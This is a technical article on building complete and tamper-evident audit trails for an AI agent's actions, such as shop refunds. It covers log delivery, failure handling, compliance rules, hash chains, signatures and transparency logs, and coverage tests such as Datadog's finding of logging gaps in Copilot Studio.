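The Collector counts what it receives and sends. OpenTelemetry's *Internal telemetry* lists these measurements for log records and similar ones whose names end in `_spans` for trace data.

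| Measurement | What it counts | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| `otelcol_receiver_accepted_log_records` | Records that entered the Collector | Compare with the number the harness made |
| `otelcol_receiver_refused_log_records` | Records the Collector could not take in | The sender may retry or may lose them |
| `otelcol_exporter_queue_size` and `otelcol_exporter_queue_capacity` | Batches waiting, and the most the queue can hold | A steady rise gives early warning |
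| `otelcol_exporter_enqueue_failed_log_records` | Records that could not enter the queue | Probably lost unless the source still has a copy |
| `otelcol_exporter_send_failed_log_records` | Records the Collector failed to send | May include records that arrived on a later attempt |
| `otelcol_exporter_sent_log_records` | Records the store accepted | Compare with the number in the store |

Failed sends are the hardest to interpret. OpenTelemetry warns that they don't necessarily mean loss, because the Collector may retry. *Log pipeline metrics*, a technical note on these counters, adds that each attempt counts separately and that any error marks the whole batch as failed. If so, a batch of 100 records that fails three times and then arrives adds 300 to the failure count, although the shop has lost nothing. A shop needs to find out how its own version counts such a batch before using the counter.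 An alert can go off at the first enqueue failure but has to wait for a sustained rise in failed sends.

By default the Collector makes these numbers available only on its own machine, so another program has to collect them and raise the alert. The Collector also logs messages when it starts or stops dropping data, but it keeps only the first ten messages in each ten-second period and every hundredth after that. If it produces 500 warnings in ten seconds, 14 reach the log, so counting warnings is a poor way to estimate the loss.

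The counters don't include records that never reached the Collector. A stopped Collector also reports no failures, so operators use sequence numbers and heartbeats as well.

### Microsoft's lost security logs in 2024

For more than two weeks in September 2024, Microsoft lost part of its cloud customers' security logs. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, which quotes Microsoft's preliminary review, engineers rolled out a fix for a bug in the log collection service, and the fix triggered another bug in Microsoft's monitoring agents (ordinary forwarding programs, not AI agents). From about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, some of these agents malfunctioned while uploading logs to Microsoft's internal logging platform.

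Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September, but the press reports do not explain how. Customers had little reason to suspect a fault, because it affected only log collection and all their services kept running.

About two weeks after the detection, engineers began periodically restarting the affected programs or servers, which partly helped. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* dates the loss from 2 to 19 September and says some logs may have reached customers late after the workaround. This suggests that some of the data had been waiting on the affected machines. Other data was permanently lost. Microsoft later rolled back a service change to fix the fault.

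The incident potentially affected eight services. The most important for security were Entra, which records who signs in, and Sentinel, which produces security alerts. The others were Azure Monitor, Azure Virtual Desktop, Azure Logic Apps, Azure Healthcare APIs, Azure Trusted Signing and Power Platform. Entra's logs also feed Microsoft's other security products, including Purview and Defender for Cloud, so the gaps affected those too.

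Microsoft told affected customers privately, and the public learned of the loss from Business Insider in October. Cybersecurity Dive quotes John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that the company had informed all affected customers. But the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he knew of two customers who had lost data and received no notice. It is unclear from the reports which account is right.

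A partial loss like this is harder to detect than a complete one, because an alert for silent sources will not go off if a source still delivers most of its records. The loss also makes later searches less reliable. A customer who investigates a stolen password and finds no suspicious sign-in between 2 and 19 September may have found none because the logs are missing. Microsoft said it would monitor the health of its logging system and close gaps in its tests of the whole path from source to store.

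### Duplicates are better than losses

A forwarder can deliver records in two ways when the network is unreliable. With at-most-once delivery, it sends each record once and keeps no copy. If 1 percent of transmissions fail, the shop loses about 100 of its 10,000 records a day. With at-least-once delivery, the forwarder keeps a copy until the audit store acknowledges receipt, and resends the record if no acknowledgment arrives. If the store saved the record but the acknowledgment was lost, the store receives the record twice.

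Duplicates can cause false findings. With two copies of record 5181, a report would show refunds of $168 for one kettle, and the shop would appear to have broken its rule of one refund per order. At-least-once delivery is still the right choice for an audit trail, because a program can remove duplicates at any time but nobody can restore a record that has no surviving copy.

To remove duplicates, the store ignores any record whose identifier it already has. The harness must assign the identifier when it creates the record, and every retry must use the same identifier. If the forwarder assigned a new one each time it sent a record, the store would treat the copies as different events.

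A store needs the record identifier to detect duplicates, because different records can share an idempotency key. Records 5180 and 5181 both contain the key K-903 because they describe two attempts at the same payment. A store that removed duplicates by that key would keep the attempt with the unknown outcome and discard the one that succeeded.

If two records have the same identifier but different contents, the store should keep both and raise an alert, because either the software has a fault or someone has changed one of them. To detect duplicates, the store also has to keep each identifier for as long as a forwarder might resend the record. If it keeps identifiers for only one day, it won't detect a duplicate that arrives from a disk buffer after a three-day outage.

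At-least-once delivery works only if every stage guarantees it. By default, the Collector confirms receipt once a batch is in its queue. The harness may then delete its own copy, leaving the only one in the Collector's memory. If the Collector crashes at that point, the shop loses a record that the harness treats as delivered.

The Collector can be set to wait for the store to respond before it confirms receipt. *Tier-1 Audit Log Processing and Security Proposals*, a set of designs for audit logging with OpenTelemetry, notes that waiting for each record's result reveals failures at once but slows down the application. In Bindplane's version, the setting also turns off the queue on disk. Saving each record to disk before confirming receipt is usually better, because the harness then waits only for a disk rather than a distant store.

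### A crash between the refund and its record

Reliable delivery can't recover a record that the harness never made. If the harness pays a refund before recording it, a crash between the two steps leaves the refund without a record. If it records the refund first, a crash leaves a record of a refund that never happened.

Inside a single database, a technique called the transactional outbox solves the problem. In one transaction, the harness marks order 20417 as refunded and adds an audit record to a table called the outbox. The database makes either all the changes in a transaction or none of them, so a crash can't leave it with the refund but no audit record, or the reverse. A separate program reads the outbox, sends each record to the central store and deletes it once the store acknowledges it. If that program crashes after sending a record but before deleting it, it will send the record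 again, so the store still has to remove duplicates.

The payment service is outside this transaction. The shop's database can undo its own changes, but it can't undo a refund at another company. For an outside action the harness needs two records:

1. It writes an intent record to disk. The record contains the order, the amount, the approval and the idempotency key, and states that the harness is about to request the refund. Record 5178, the tool call "refund", can serve this purpose if it has these fields.
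2. It sends the request to the payment service.
3. It writes an outcome record that refers to the intent record and contains the service's answer.

When the harness restarts after a crash, it looks for intent records without an outcome. The table shows what it would find.

| Moment of the crash | Intent record | Refund | What the payment service has under K-903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intent is on disk | None | Not made | Nothing |
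| After the intent, before the request | Present | Not made | Nothing |
| After the refund, before the reply arrives | Present | Made | PS-66120 |
| After the reply, before the outcome is on disk | Present | Made | PS-66120 |

In the last three cases the harness has the same evidence, an intent record without an outcome, so it has to query the payment service to find out whether the customer has the money. If the service finds PS-66120, the harness writes the outcome record and notes that it came from a later check. If the service finds nothing, the request may still be on its way, so the harness should either wait or, after checking that the employee's approval is still valid, repeat the request with the same key.

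This procedure depends on what the payment service offers. Some services delete idempotency keys after a fixed time, and a retry after that could refund the customer twice. Others may have no search by key, so an employee has to look for the refund by order number, amount and time, or wait for the next account statement. Until the refund is confirmed or ruled out, the shop should record the outcome as "unknown". The shop should check these limits before it lets an agent make refunds.

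The confirmation email needs less care. The harness may not be able to check whether the mail service received a particular message, but a duplicate confirmation does the customer little harm, so the harness can send the email again and record both attempts.

The number of intent records without an outcome is also useful to track. A few are normal while payments are in progress, but if any are more than ten minutes old, either payments are getting stuck or the harness is failing to record their outcomes.

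### Failing open or failing closed

If the harness can't record an action, it can carry on without a record (fail open) or refuse to act (fail closed).

The argument for failing closed is that nobody can properly review an unrecorded refund. If the agent keeps paying while the log is down, a thief only has to disable the log first. Stopping also makes the fault visible. Customers notice missing refunds but not missing records, so the log can stay broken for months if the agent keeps paying.

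The main argument against failing closed is the downtime it causes. A store that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 43 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month, and a fail-closed agent would be stopped for that long. If each refund also needs a gateway and an approval server that are equally reliable, and the three never fail at the same time, the agent would be stopped for about 130 minutes a month.

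A 43-minute delay to a kettle refund is an inconvenience, but an agent that reroutes traffic around a failing part of a telephone network could do more harm by stopping than by leaving a gap in its trail. Failing closed also lets an attacker stop the business by overloading the log store. When the agent stops, employees may make refunds by hand and keep worse records than the agent did. After a few such outages, a manager may order the rule turned off permanently.

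The agent doesn't need the central store for each action, though both arguments assume it does. The harness can write each record to a local disk before the agent acts, and leave delivery to the forwarder. A 43-minute outage of the store then only delays the records. The agent has to stop only if the local write fails, which should happen far less often than a failure of the network or the store.

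The local write has to be durable. A record survives a power cut only if it is on the physical disk, so the harness must have the operating system write it there and wait for confirmation. The disk must also outlast the program. Many cloud services delete a program's temporary storage when the program stops, so a record written there is no safer than one in memory.

Developers are working on ready-made software for this. apeirora's *Audit Log Proof of Concept for OpenTelemetry* is part of an effort to make OpenTelemetry suitable for audit logs. *POC for go auditlog sdk* (MJarmo, 2025) presents a prototype that lets Go programs keep audit records in append-only local files.

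Even with a local disk, the shop needs a rule for which actions to stop and when. The limits below are only examples.

| Condition | Order lookups | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| The store is unreachable, but the local disk works | Continue | Continue, and alert an engineer |
| The oldest undelivered record is four hours old, or the disk is 80 percent full | Continue | Pause new refunds |
| The harness cannot write to the local disk | Continue, and count the unrecorded lookups | Stop immediately |

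The second condition is there because an undelivered record has only one copy. If the machine breaks, the shop loses the record, and an administrator or an intruder could change it before anyone else has seen it. Which actions count as consequential depends on the business. Looking up an order at the shop is harmless, but an auditor at a hospital may want to know when a patient's file was read, so the hospital's agent should stop reading files when it can't record the access.

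Failing closed works only before an action. If the disk fails after the harness has written the intent record and made the refund, the money has already gone. The harness should keep the outcome in memory, start no new refunds, and write the outcome as soon as it can. If it crashes before then, the intent record still triggers the check with the payment service.

The rule also works only if the harness detects the failure. If the Collector confirms receipt and then discards the record, the harness treats the delivery as successful and carries on. A fail-closed agent can therefore run for months with an incomplete trail.

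### What NIST and the card industry require

Control AU-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires an organization to alert people it has chosen, within a time it has set, when audit logging fails, and then to take further actions of its own choice. NIST's examples include shutting down the system, overwriting the oldest records and no longer producing records. The organization may also decide that the alert is enough. AU-5 therefore permits both failing open and failing closed, provided that the organization sends the alert.

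The control also has five optional enhancements. CSF Tools' *AU-5* lists two of them in the high baseline, NIST's standard set of controls for high-impact systems. These are a warning when storage reaches a chosen percentage of capacity and real-time alerts for chosen types of failure. The other three are in no baseline, whether low, moderate or high. One rejects or delays network traffic when the log can't keep up. Another requires a full or partial shutdown, or a mode with limited functions, unless the organization has an alternative way to log. The last provides such an alternative, which may cover only part of the normal log. A shop that writes to a local disk and pauses only refunds would combine the limited mode with the alternative log.

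Organizations fill in the blanks differently. Tarleton State University's *AU-5* requires a system to overwrite the oldest records or shut down automatically. The university says this is meant to prevent unaudited incidents, but overwriting makes room for records of new events by destroying the evidence of old ones. McLennan Community College's *Response to Audit Logging Process Failures* distinguishes between a program failing to log, a failure to send records to the central system, and a failure of the central system itself. It requires each system's owner to monitor for these failures, set alert thresholds and name the people who receive the alerts. Other organizations could copy this approach, because each of the three failures may need a different engineer.

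Businesses that handle payment cards must follow a stricter rule, Requirement 10.7 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). When a critical security control such as audit logging, a firewall or anti-malware software fails, they must detect the failure promptly, raise an alert and deal with it. Until 31 March 2025 this was mandatory only for service providers, which handle card data for other companies, but it now applies to every organization under the standard. A shop that leaves all card handling to a payment service may not have to report on this requirement, but the requirement is still a good model for the agent's audit trail.

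The current version also covers the mechanisms for reviewing logs. If the shop's morning search for unapproved refunds stops examining new records, that counts as a failure even when every record arrives. The standard doesn't define "promptly" in hours, so the shop has to set its own limit, as it does under AU-5.

After a failure, the standard also requires the business to restore the control and resume monitoring, find the cause, prevent a recurrence, and deal with any security problems that arose in the meantime. The business must also document when the failure began and ended. For the shop, this means checking refunds from that period against the payment service's records and entering the start and end times in the audit trail itself. A reviewer who later finds no refunds logged between 14:00 and 14:43 can see that the log was down.

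## Making missing and altered records show

The shop can document an outage only if someone notices it, and a missing record normally leaves no trace. But if the harness adds a few extra fields when it creates each record, a later reader can tell whether a record is missing or someone has changed an amount.

### Sequence numbers

The simplest of these fields is a sequence number. The harness gives each record the next whole number, and the store checks for numbers that haven't arrived. If it has 5181 and 5184 but not 5182 or 5183, two records are missing. The records on either side show roughly when the harness wrote the missing ones. The gap doesn't show what they contained or whether they were delayed, lost or deleted.

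Sharif's format has no sequence number. Each record has a random identifier and also contains the identifier of the record before it. A reviewer who can't find the previous record knows that at least one record is missing, but can't tell how many.

The check for gaps in record numbers has to cover all the records from one source. The record numbers in run 7732 jump from 5171 to 5173 because 5172 belongs to another customer's run, but a reviewer with access only to run 7732 can't tell whether 5172 was lost. A second counter, numbering the run's own records from 1 to 9, lets that reviewer tell the difference.

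The harness should assign each record's sequence number when it creates the record. If the forwarder assigned the numbers, a record lost from the harness's memory would never have had one, so its loss would leave no gap. Database-generated numbers can have gaps where nothing is missing, because many databases skip a number whenever they cancel a transaction.

Some gaps are temporary, because a batch may be retried for several minutes while later batches get through. The store could wait ten minutes before reporting a gap, then withdraw the report if the missing records arrive.

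An event for which the harness creates no record doesn't use up a number. Sequence numbers therefore reveal delivery failures but not capture failures.

### Restarts and parallel branches

If the harness keeps its counter only in memory, the numbering restarts at 1 after a crash. The store then receives a second, different record numbered 1 and may discard it as a duplicate.

The usual remedy is to number the starts of the program as well. Record 5185 of the 17th start becomes 17-5185, and the first record after the restart is 18-1. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) applies this idea to syslog, an old and widely used log format. The sender adds signed blocks, each with a number for the current start, the number of the first message it covers and a count of the messages.

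A start number can hide the loss of the last records before a restart. If the harness had reached 17-5190 when it crashed but the store has records only up to 17-5185, the step to 18-1 looks normal. The first record after a restart should include the last number the harness used before the crash. If the harness saves each number to disk before using it, even records that existed only in memory will show up as a gap. A jump from start 17 to start 19 means that no records from start 18 reached the store.

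Busy companies run several copies of the same harness. If all the copies use the name "harness A", the store receives several records numbered 5186, so each copy needs its own name.

Parallel branches cause similar confusion. They can share a counter as long as only one branch can take a number at a time. Sharif's draft instead forbids branching within a session, so each parallel branch needs its own session, with its own series of numbers. The delegation record in the parent session must refer to the new session, so a reviewer who finds a reference to a session with no records knows that a whole branch is missing.

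### Heartbeats and alarms

A gap in the record numbers appears only when a later record arrives. If the forwarder loses records 5186 to 5190 and the agent then has nothing to do for an hour, the series ends at 5185 for that hour and shows no gap.

A heartbeat, a signal that the harness sends at fixed intervals even when it has nothing to report, closes this hole if it includes a running count:

`harness A, start 17, 14:09:00, last record 5190`

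If a heartbeat gives the record count as 5190 and the store has records only up to 5185, the store can report that five are late or lost. Without the count, the heartbeat would show only that the harness is running and that the route works at least some of the time. A forwarder that drops one record in five would still deliver most heartbeats, so the fault would usually go unnoticed.

An alarm should go off only after several heartbeats in a row are missing. Suppose the harness sends one a minute and the network loses 1 percent of them at random. An alarm at every missing heartbeat would go off falsely about 14 times a day. An alarm after three missing in a row would go off falsely about once in two years and still report a dead source within about three minutes.

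The heartbeat has to use the same queue, forwarder and password as the records. If it went straight to the monitoring program, it would keep arriving after the forwarder's password had expired. The alarm must use a different route. If the shop's alert system reads error messages from the central store, it won't receive the forwarder's error about an expired password, because the forwarder needs that password to deliver it. A monitor on another machine, with its own credentials, should detect that the heartbeat has stopped and text an engineer through a separate service.

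The monitor may also break down. To catch this, it can send a signal every ten minutes to an outside service that phones someone if the signal stops. That service may fail too, but the shop will miss a log failure only if the monitor and the service both fail at the same time as the log.

The monitor also needs a list of the sources that should send it heartbeats. If it builds the list from the heartbeats it receives, it will not raise an alarm about a new copy of the harness that was never set up to send them. The list should come from the system that installs and starts the programs.

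### A hash chain over three refunds

Numbers and heartbeats don't reveal that someone has changed the amount in an existing record. A hash chain can. Sharif's March draft computes each link as follows:

prev_hash(*N*) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(*N* − 1))))

JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, rewrites a record in a standard form with its fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, so the same data always gives the same digest. The "hex" step writes the SHA-256 digest as text.

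Suppose a customer returns a kettle, a toaster and a lamp in one session. These are simplified records with shortened, invented digests:

```
record 0  {"event":"session_start","prev_hash":null}
record 1  {"item":"kettle","prev_hash":"c1d0…","refund":"84.00"}
record 2  {"item":"toaster","prev_hash":"58ae…","refund":"30.00"}
record 3  {"item":"lamp","prev_hash":"e207…","refund":"45.00"}
```

1. The harness writes record 0 to mark the start of the session. No record comes before it, so its `prev_hash` is null.
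2. The harness computes the digest of record 0, c1d0…, and puts it in record 1.
3. It computes the digest of the whole of record 1, 58ae…, and puts it in record 2. Record 1 contains c1d0…, so this digest also depends on record 0.
4. It computes e207… from record 2 and puts it in record 3.

Now someone with access to the store changes the kettle refund from 84.00 to 48.00. A verifier recomputes each record's digest and compares it with the digest stored in the next record.

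| Comparison | Computed now | In the next record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 0 with record 1 | c1d0… | c1d0… | Match |
| Record 1 with record 2 | 9b73… | 58ae… | No match |
| Record 2 with record 3 | e207… | e207… | Match |

Under the draft's procedure, the chain is broken at record 2 because the digest in that record doesn't match record 1. Record 2 still matches the digest in record 3, so the change must be in record 1.

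If only the amount in record 1 was changed, the auditor can recover the original by trying values until one gives the digest 58ae… again.

Sharif requires the verifier to flag a broken chain as tampered, although he lists crashes during writing and damaged storage as other possible causes. A log also fails verification if a record's timestamp is earlier than the previous record's, which can happen after a harmless clock correction. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, but not enough to accuse anyone of tampering.

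### What a valid chain leaves open

Anyone who can delete from the store can remove records from the end of the chain. Without record 3, records 0 to 2 are still a valid chain, because nothing in them depends on later records. For the same reason, no digest protects the latest record. Someone could change the lamp refund in that record from 45.00 to 450.00, and every comparison would still match.

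Sharif's remedy is a closing record with a digest of the whole session and, preferably, the number of records. But the draft only recommends closing a session this way, and none of the five steps in its verification procedure checks for a closing record. A missing closing record may mean that the harness crashed or that someone deleted the end of the session.

The draft's way of handling crashes can hide a deletion. It recommends that a monitoring system add an artificial closing record, with "crash_recovery" as the trigger, to any session that ended without one. If someone has deleted the records of the last three refunds, the added record will make the shortened session look like an ordinary crash. The monitor should first compare the number of the last stored record with the count in the last heartbeat, and include both numbers in the closing record.

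Sharif gives each session its own chain, so someone can delete a whole session without breaking any link. A single chain across all of a harness's sessions would reveal that deletion, but neither design would reveal a session that the harness never recorded.

An intruder can also repair a chain after changing it. If record 1 was altered, the intruder puts its new digest in record 2, puts the new digest of record 2 in record 3, and continues to the end. At Sharif's estimate of about 0.11 milliseconds to convert and hash a record, rebuilding a chain with a year of the shop's records would take less than seven minutes. The hash function needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the store can do this.

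An employee can also get around the chain by misusing the tombstones that replace erased records. To hide an $840 refund, the employee can replace its record with a tombstone that gives a customer's erasure request as the reason. In the March draft, the tombstone keeps the original record's signature, which can't match the new content, so the signature doesn't show who made the deletion. The shop should require each tombstone to have a new signature and the number of an erasure request that an auditor can look up.

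A chain can also preserve a false record. If the harness records an approval that no employee gave, the chain will protect that record against later changes.

### Signatures

The harness can digitally sign each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, an administrator who can edit the store can rebuild the digests but not the signatures. Sharif estimates that signing takes one to two milliseconds per record, which is too short a delay to justify leaving it out.

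Signatures are optional in the draft, however, and its verifier checks only those that are present. An intruder can therefore rebuild the chain without signatures, and the chain will pass verification. The shop's verifier should reject every unsigned record. Even then, it will accept a chain whose last records have been removed, because the remaining signatures are valid.

Signatures don't protect against someone who holds the key. An intruder on the harness's machine who has the key could rebuild and re-sign a year of records in about two hours. Some schemes limit the damage by replacing the key at short intervals and destroying the old one, so an intruder who breaks in at 15:00 can't forge records from 14:00. This doesn't help if the shop itself is suspected, because it could have kept the old keys. Kühlewind and Birkholz conclude that an agent that records itself can produce useful data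 but can't, by itself, give a third party a record that nobody can later disown.

### External anchors and a register of sessions

An external anchor is a copy of the latest digest and record count that the shop gives to someone outside its control, such as its accountant or a commercial timestamping service. Suppose the accountant receives this line:

`harness A, 15:00:00, 5550 records, latest digest 3fa9…`

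If an auditor later finds only 5,540 records up to that point, ten are missing. If there are 5,550 but the digest differs, someone has changed at least one of them. The shop can't hide either problem by repairing the chain, even with every key, because it can't change the accountant's copy. A digest alone would also reveal the deletion, but not how many records were missing.

Sharif recommends anchoring the digest of each finished session. An agent that works on one task for three weeks would then have no anchor until the end, and a session that crashes might never get one. Anchoring at fixed intervals is safer. A 100-byte line every minute adds up to about 53 megabytes a year. The shop writes about seven records a minute, so an intruder could alter or delete about that many before the next anchor covered them.

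An anchor doesn't cover sessions that never entered the chain. For those, the shop needs a register that lists every session before it starts, kept by a program other than the harness. The gateway that holds the payment password is a good place for it, because it can refuse refunds from any session that isn't listed. An auditor then compares the register with the sessions in the trail to find any that are missing. The register also needs sequence numbers and an anchor, or someone could delete a session and its entry without being noticed.

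*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes something similar for agents instead of sessions. Its log records when an agent is created, suspended, reinstated, retired or revoked, and the platform that governs the agent signs each entry. An auditor could use the log to find an agent that has no audit trail. But it doesn't cover refunds or other actions unless the operator adds them.

### Transparency logs

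Checking a hash chain between two anchors requires every record between them. The shop can do this quickly, but an auditor who wants to verify one customer's refund also has to receive other customers' records. For a very large log, the amount of data is also a problem.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved both problems with a Merkle tree, in which digests are combined in pairs until only one, the root, is left. With four records it looks like this:

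```
              root
            /      \
        D(0,1)     D(2,3)
        /    \     /    \
      D0     D1   D2     D3
```

D1 is the digest of record 1, D(0,1) is the digest of D0 and D1 together, and the root is the digest of D(0,1) and D(2,3). The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that record 1 is in the log, the operator supplies the record, D0 and D(2,3). The auditor computes D1, then D(0,1), then the root, and compares it with the published root, without seeing any other record. Each doubling of the log adds only one digest to the proof. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed a proof of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have required 800 megabytes.

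The operator must also prove that it has only added records to the log. Suppose it published one root when the log had three records and another when it had seven. The auditor needs five digests: one for records 0 and 1 together, one each for records 2 and 3, one for records 4 and 5 together, and one for record 6. The auditor combines all five to compute the later root, then combines only the first two to compute the earlier one. If both results match the published roots, nobody has changed the first three records since the earlier root was published.

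Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator is completely untrustworthy. Such an operator could keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to the customer. Each version would pass every check if examined alone. To catch this, auditors have to compare the roots they receive, or the operator has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Two different roots for the same number of records prove that something is wrong. Hood wants outside witnesses to countersign the roots, but leaves the procedure for a later version.

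These methods expose missing or altered records only if someone checks. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows that nobody will audit a record can change it without being discovered. Their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, so speed is not an obstacle.

The current standard for such logs is the IETF's SCITT architecture, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it for statements about software, such as lists of components and test results. It generalizes Certificate Transparency, the public logging of the certificates that identify websites. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using it for agents' audit records. For the kettle refund it would work like this:

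1. The harness signs the intent record and sends it, or only its digest, to a transparency service.
2. The service verifies the signature and applies its published registration policy.
3. It adds the record to its log, which must be append-only and must look the same to everyone with access.
4. It returns a receipt, a signed proof that the record is in the log. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt without contacting the service.

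According to Birkholz and colleagues, registration under the standard proves only that the issuer made a statement, not that the statement is true, and an issuer can register some statements and withhold others. They advise recipients to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. The shop can block unregistered refunds this way by having the gateway pay only after it has checked a receipt for the intent record. However, refunds then stop whenever the transparency service is unavailable, which is the problem of failing closed again.

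Kühlewind and Birkholz would register important records with more than one service, in case one is dishonest. They acknowledge that their design can't deal with an outside service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators in every role who work together to deceive the auditor.

### When append-only storage is enough

Many organizations could reasonably skip most of this. Cloud providers sell storage that accepts new records and prevents anyone, even the customer's own administrators, from changing or deleting them for a set period. If the shop sends its records there and a different team controls the account, an employee can't quietly alter a refund record, and the shop doesn't need to compute proofs or organize auditors. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) accepts either read-only or tamper-evident records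 as reliable evidence.

Append-only storage also preserves the original record, which cryptography can't do. A broken chain shows that a record has changed, but in most cases nobody can restore the original from a digest. Crosby and Wallach concede that they can only detect tampering, and that it is impractical to stop a dishonest operator from destroying records.

But an auditor who doesn't trust the shop, such as a regulator who suspects it of hiding unapproved refunds, needs to know that the lock was on the whole time, that nobody could bypass it, and that the shop hasn't filled a second store with a cleaner history. The storage provider can confirm the lock, but it can't confirm that there is only one store. Crosby and Wallach write in the slides for their talk that the security of write-only appliances "depends on correct operation". With an anchor, the regulator can check the records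 against a digest that the shop released before the dispute began.

The best starting point for the shop is append-only storage under separate control, with sequence numbers and heartbeats. Lost records are more common than forged ones, and a chain with no anchor adds little protection against anyone who can rewrite the store. An anchor is easy enough to add from the beginning. A transparency log is worth the effort when several companies that don't trust each other rely on the same trail, or when outsiders need to verify single records without seeing the rest.

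### Which mechanism reveals which failure

| Failure | What reveals it | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the middle of a series | Gap in the sequence numbers | The harness assigned the numbers, and a later record arrives |
| Loss of the latest records | Running count in the next heartbeat | The harness is still running |
| Loss during a crash | Last number used, in the first record after the restart | The harness saved the number to disk |
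| Stopped source or route | Missing heartbeats | The monitor expects the source and has its own route for alarms |
| Change to a record, or a deletion or insertion in the middle | Broken hash chain | Nobody has rebuilt the chain |
| Chain rebuilt without the private key | Missing or invalid signatures | The verifier rejects unsigned records |
| Chain rebuilt with the private key | External anchor | The change affects records from before the latest anchor |
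| Deletion at the end of a chain | Count in an anchor or heartbeat | Someone outside the store kept the count |
| Deletion disguised as an erasure request | Signed tombstone with a request number | An auditor looks up the request |
| Session with no records | Register of sessions | The session can't act without registering |
| Different histories for different auditors | Two roots for the same number of records | The auditors compare roots |
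| Event without a record in a registered session, or a false record | Nothing in the trail itself | Comparison with an outside record |

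## Testing whether the trail is complete

An event that the harness never recorded doesn't leave a gap in the sequence numbers or break a hash chain, so the shop needs evidence from outside the trail to find it.

Financial auditors face the same problem when a company leaves sales out of its books. According to *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor can instead start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment has a recorded sale. Similarly, the shop's reviewer can check whether recorded refunds had approval by sampling fifty from the trail. To find unrecorded refunds, the reviewer has to pick fifty from the payment service's list and look for each one in the trail.

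Zhao proves that the shop can support the claim that every refund was approved only if it has independent records that would have shown any unapproved refund. Signatures and hash chains can't replace those records.

Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs, while a log outside the harness exposed every falsehood. When twenty people read records with one careful alteration each, with three readers per record, a majority of the three recognized only 37 percent of the records as altered.

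### A coverage test in six steps

In a coverage test, someone performs known actions, writes them down and looks for their records. The tester's own notes are the outside evidence.

1. **List every event type the trail should contain.** The list comes from the shop's own design and from vendors' documentation. It should include refusals, timeouts, retries and handovers as well as successful actions.
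2. **Perform each one separately.** The tester notes the exact time, the account and the values that should appear in the record.
3. **Wait out the stated delay.** A community troubleshooting guide by judeper for Microsoft's audit log suggests looking for an ordinary Copilot action after 30 minutes, but allowing up to four hours for administrative events about agents.
4. **Search as a reviewer would.** The tester uses a reviewer's permissions and searches by time and account as well as by event name, in case the record has an unexpected name.
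5. **Compare the notes with the results.** This includes the fields, because the Microsoft 365 Copilot defect could have passed a test that only counted entries.
6. **Repeat after every change.** This covers changes to the model, harness, tools, gateway, forwarder and store. The shop also needs a regular schedule, because a vendor may change its product without telling customers.

For the kettle refund, the tester would have an employee refuse a refund of $84, make a payment call time out so that the harness retries it, and have the second agent fail to send an email. The tester could also run two refunds at once to see whether their records get mixed up. The tester should also start a payment from a script, because a script bypasses the harness.

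Documented exceptions belong on the list too. Microsoft warns that its audit log leaves out some of the channels through which people use agents built with Copilot Studio, its tool for making custom agents. It also says that one action can trigger several events, so the number of records doesn't show the number of actions. Microsoft says a separate monitoring feed for the same agents omits sessions in which the user hasn't signed in, agents that serve several customer organizations, and any agent whose name is longer than 42 characters. A company could therefore lose an agent's monitoring data by giving the agent a name over that limit, and a test with a short name would not reveal this.

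Test actions must take the same route as real ones. A payment service's test mode may use different servers and logs, so the shop should also make a few small real refunds to its own card. The shop can give these refunds a special order number to exclude them from its reports, but the audit pipeline should process their records like any others.

### The Copilot Studio gaps

Datadog Security Labs ran this kind of test on Copilot Studio in 2025. Its report, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), describes how its researchers noticed, while working on another topic, that changes to some agent settings produced no entries in Microsoft's audit log. Microsoft's documentation listed these events and said that administrative activities were logged by default for every customer.

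The researchers created a new agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, shared it with other users and published it. After 30 minutes the log contained only two types of entry, one for the agent's creation and one for a general system call. They waited 24 hours for late records, searched again and found that four events documented in Microsoft's list were still missing.

| Change to the agent | August 2025 | October 2025 | From November 2025 |
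|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings | Absent | Logged | Inconsistent |
| Logging settings | Absent | Logged | Inconsistent |
| Sharing | Absent | Logged | No new fault reported |
| Publication | Absent | Logged | No new fault reported |

These are changes a reviewer would particularly want to see, because they affect who can use an agent and what it records.

Datadog Security Labs reported the gaps on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced them within two weeks, rated them "important" and fixed the logging by early October. On 15 October the researchers confirmed that all four events appeared. They had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft decided it was being logged as intended and changed the documentation instead.

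On 13 November the researchers reported that two of the four events had failed a repeat of the test. Later attempts produced the two events occasionally or not at all. In December Microsoft said another fix would arrive by mid-January, but on 2 March 2026 it said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

Datadog sells security monitoring, including alerts for some of these events, so it benefits from attention to the subject. The original finding has outside confirmation because Microsoft reproduced and fixed the gaps. The evidence for the later fault is weaker because it comes mainly from Datadog's own tests.

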